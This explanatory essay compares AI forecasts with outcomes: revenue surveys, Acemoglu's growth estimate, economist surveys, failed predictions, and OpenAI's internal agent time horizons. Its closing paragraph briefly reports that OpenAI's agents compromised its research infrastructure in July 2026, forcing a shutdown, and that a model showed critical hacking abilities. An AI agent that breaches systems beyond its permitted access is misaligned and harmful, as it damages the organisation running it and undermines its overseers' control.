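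The recent speed-up is a particular problem for forecasts based on training compute alone. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of three changes that came within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more compute each time a model runs, and models that write out their reasoning. The first two are increases in compute, so a scaling argument that counted them might explain the faster growth, but companies publish too little about either for outsiders to check. Public data on the training compute of closed models has also been scarce since early 2025, which leaves less evidence about the period of faster growth.

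## Forecasts of practical use and economic effect

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a model can do in a test, while revenue, employment and economic growth depend on how people use it. Forecasters have made different mistakes about these economic outcomes than about test performance. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey predicted most benchmark scores closely, but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies reached.

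### Revenue and public concern

The survey asked respondents to predict the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning their revenue rate at that time extended to a full year. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was $16 billion and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the shortfall came from the survey, which gave respondents a current figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Multiplying the correct figure by 3.4 gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated baseline explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The other $8 billion or so came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose by a factor of about 4.8.

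Epoch AI does the calculation slightly differently. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Some may also have misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which would be lower. But of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, only two referred to the full year, and the rest were vague.

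Growth may explain even more of the miss than this. For a respondent who noticed that the $4.7 billion baseline dated from August, reaching $16 billion by the end of 2025 meant 16 months of growth at about 2.5 times a year. Revenue had grown at about the same rate in the last four months of 2024, when it rose from $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion. A log-linear extrapolation of that growth through 2025 gives $16 billion, the same as the median, while adding the same number of dollars every four months gives only $11.5 billion. The match with the median is partly luck, because few respondents could have known the December figures. The median was still far too low because growth sped up.

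The same respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, and it rose to about 0.6%. A few respondents expected more than 5%, because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would alarm the public. Epoch AI suspects that many people chose a round number. A general tendency to expect too little change can't explain both answers, since respondents predicted that concern would grow about fivefold and revenue about 3.4-fold.

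Epoch AI partly blames a lack of data, because forecasters had years of benchmark scores to extrapolate but much less information about use. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as skeptics predict. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than even these unusually optimistic forecasters expected. But a company may pay for AI well before the AI helps it get more work done.

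### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known skeptical forecast of AI's economic effect. Erdil breaks it down as follows:

1. Language models could automate about 20% of the work in the US economy, with each task weighted by the wages it earns.
2. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate only 23% of that work. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
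3. Where they do, they would save about 30% of the labor cost. Labor makes up about half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total cost would fall by 15%.

Multiplying the three gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Erdil objects to basing a ten-year forecast on the abilities of current systems. The 20% comes from research published in 2023, and AI may be able to do much more by 2034. If language models could automate 60% of the work by then, and half of that were worth automating, the same formula would give 4.5% instead of 0.7%. If they could automate all of the work and all of it were worth automating, the result would be 15%, or about 1.4% a year, which is the most the formula can give unless the cost saving also rises. The formula also leaves out products that don't exist yet and any effect of AI on the speed of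 research.

Erdil concedes that the estimate is reasonable for a technology best described as "LLMs, but better". Its defenders understand it in roughly the same way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, describes it as an estimate of realistic near-term adoption. Acemoglu found that most of the tasks language models could affect are low in value, beyond what AI can yet do reliably, or both. Someone who agrees with Acemoglu about how automation affects the economy could still forecast explosive growth by assuming much more capable AI.

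Other economists have reached much higher estimates without assuming much new ability. Aghion and Bunel also started from research on which tasks GPT-4 could perform, but they included what it could do with additional software built around it. They estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure, depending on how widely companies adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. So although Erdil identified a real weakness in Acemoglu's estimate, which can't be checked before 2034, the assumptions about adoption matter at least as much.

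### What economists and AI experts expect

Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They grouped the company employees and policy researchers together as AI experts. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. About 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so people with a particular interest in AI may be overrepresented.

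Participants estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios much like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and superforecasters about 13%.

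They then forecast US economic growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median forecasts of average yearly growth.

| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
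| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Anchoring may not explain why the overall forecasts are very close to the 2.4% average of the preceding five years. They are higher than the usual government and private forecasts, which are about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Economists also gave reasons for expecting little change, including slow adoption, an aging population and the gradual effect of earlier technologies.

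Better forecasts of AI ability would change these numbers less than one might expect. If the median economist were certain of the rapid scenario, their growth forecast for this decade would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less about how soon such AI would arrive. Teaching economists to reason from compute would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

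The scenarios describe what AI can do, and the organizers reminded participants that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. These possible delays make the economists' forecast of 3.3% growth by 2030 easy to defend, even in the rapid scenario. Their forecast of only 3.5% for the late 2040s is harder to defend, because companies would have had almost twenty years to adopt machines that surpass people at most tasks. AI experts raised their forecast by 1.6 points between the two periods, to 5.3%, while economists raised theirs by 0.2. Over 25 years, an economy would grow to 2.4 times its original size at 3.5% a year and 3.6 times at 5.3%.

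Economists were also very unsure about growth. In the rapid scenario, their median 10th percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 1%, and their median 90th percentile forecast was 7%. Some AI experts expected growth above 10%, where Karger and colleagues capped the answers for part of their analysis.

Growth data can't yet show which forecast of AI's economic effect is right. Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect of AI on the whole economy is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and an effect as small as the one Acemoglu forecasts would not show up in the data. AI revenue is growing fast, but $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. If revenue kept growing 4.8 times a year, it would reach about $700 billion in two years, and an effect on the economy would be much easier to see.

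Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to that of other workers after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a company had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study that Karger and colleagues review found that wages in the most exposed parts of the US economy have not fallen.

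### Forecasts that expected too much

Forecasters have also expected practical effects much too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. But AI Forecast Ledger reports that the number of US radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and that the country still has a shortage. A 2025 projection has their number growing another 26% by 2055.

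The Ledger grades Hinton on the number of radiologists, but his prediction was about ability. Hinton could have been right that a program would read scans better than a radiologist and still have given bad career advice. Automating one part of a job often makes the rest more valuable, as Karger and colleagues note about automation in general. Hinton erred at least partly by treating a forecast of ability as a forecast of employment.

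The Ledger's other three misses are predictions by company leaders for 2025. In one, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. OpenAI's own data suggest that the prediction was about half a year early for the company itself. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its research staff, shows that the typical researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a person worked. Few employers resemble OpenAI, so the delay elsewhere is probably longer.

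Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was less accurate. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's agents needed a person to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

The third missed forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Even if this had come true, it would not have shown that AI did 90% of programmers' work. OpenAI notes that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how closely it relates to progress. In 2025 Amodei also suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, and that prediction is still open.

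Companies have met some of their deadlines. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had done so by its own measurements. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a much more modest claim than Musk's, and allowing human direction makes the goal easier to meet. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

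### AI on the companies' own work

The most direct comparison between tests and practical use draws on data from inside AI companies. Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate their models' time horizons at 80% success on internal work. Naam then converted the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizons that METR's trend would imply. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as the internal ones at both companies.

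The conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast predicted.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's second report under that main title, published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would need. These figures allow a rough check of Naam's estimate. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve through the logarithmic midpoint of each range,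 which is 2.8 hours for the first range and 5.7 hours for the second.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the horizon at 80% success barely grew, as Naam says. The horizon at 50% success, however, grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months. It doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. These numbers are only approximate, because two points per month are too few to determine a curve precisely and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data.

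Naam's ratios also depend on comparing internal work with a converted score. METR's own tests give a smaller gap. At 50% success, the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported is about 12 times the 2.2 hours in the table. At 80% success, METR's May record of 3 hours and 6 minutes is more than 11 times the 16 minutes in the table, and models released after May would probably widen the gap at 80%. Internal horizons therefore seem to be at least ten times shorter than METR's, but the ratios above 100 come mostly from the extrapolations.

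Some of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of success. METR measures whether an agent solves the task, while OpenAI's figures count only successes without human intervention. A researcher may step in to save time or change the goal even when the agent would have succeeded alone. In the first half of 2026, successes with some human help outnumbered unaided ones on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting both would more than double the success rate.

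Naam's article also responds to the objection that some real tasks are impossible. Benchmark designers can leave out tasks that nobody can solve, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October horizon at 80% success would be about 44 minutes instead of 16, counting only the possible tasks. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

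Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR's estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic gives this some support, but Naam says Anthropic was irresponsible to withhold the strongest evidence for it.

OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they assign harder work as the agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how fast models improve, though they still describe how well agents handle the work people give them.

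Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models from October, supports the direction of Naam's argument. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved. These findings fit a short internal horizon, though they don't imply a particular ratio.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value their agents highly. In October the typical researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August, partly because they switched to more expensive models. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers find the agents useful. A short horizon at 80% success therefore doesn't mean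 that AI has little practical value.

### Why ability and use diverge

An unreliable agent can still save time on jobs where its mistakes are quick to find. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and an agent gets it right 46% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the person redoes the failures, the average time falls to just under two hours. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to more than three and a half, which is slower than doing the task without the agent.

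The kind of task matters more than its length in forecasting whether an agent will succeed. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. That gap of 54 percentage points is far larger than the 11-point gap in October between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

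According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is also harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

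The parts of a project that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up the whole. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project becomes only 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, the project would be just five times as fast. This is why OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Economists describe the same effect in the wider economy, where slow progress in industries that use little AI holds back total growth. A forecaster can correctly predict a tenfold improvement in ability and still expect far too much economic growth by applying it to all work.

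Karger and colleagues cite research showing that powerful technologies can take decades to affect the whole economy. Employers have to reorganize work around a new tool, and a company's interest in automating a task may differ from society's. These are sound reasons to forecast that AI's use will change more slowly than its ability, but they don't establish how much more slowly. The revenue forecasts for 2025 show that people can also allow for too much delay.

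Laws and safety rules can keep a capable model out of use, and greater ability can make this more likely. On July 20, 2026, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On August 7, it found early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to run it in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.
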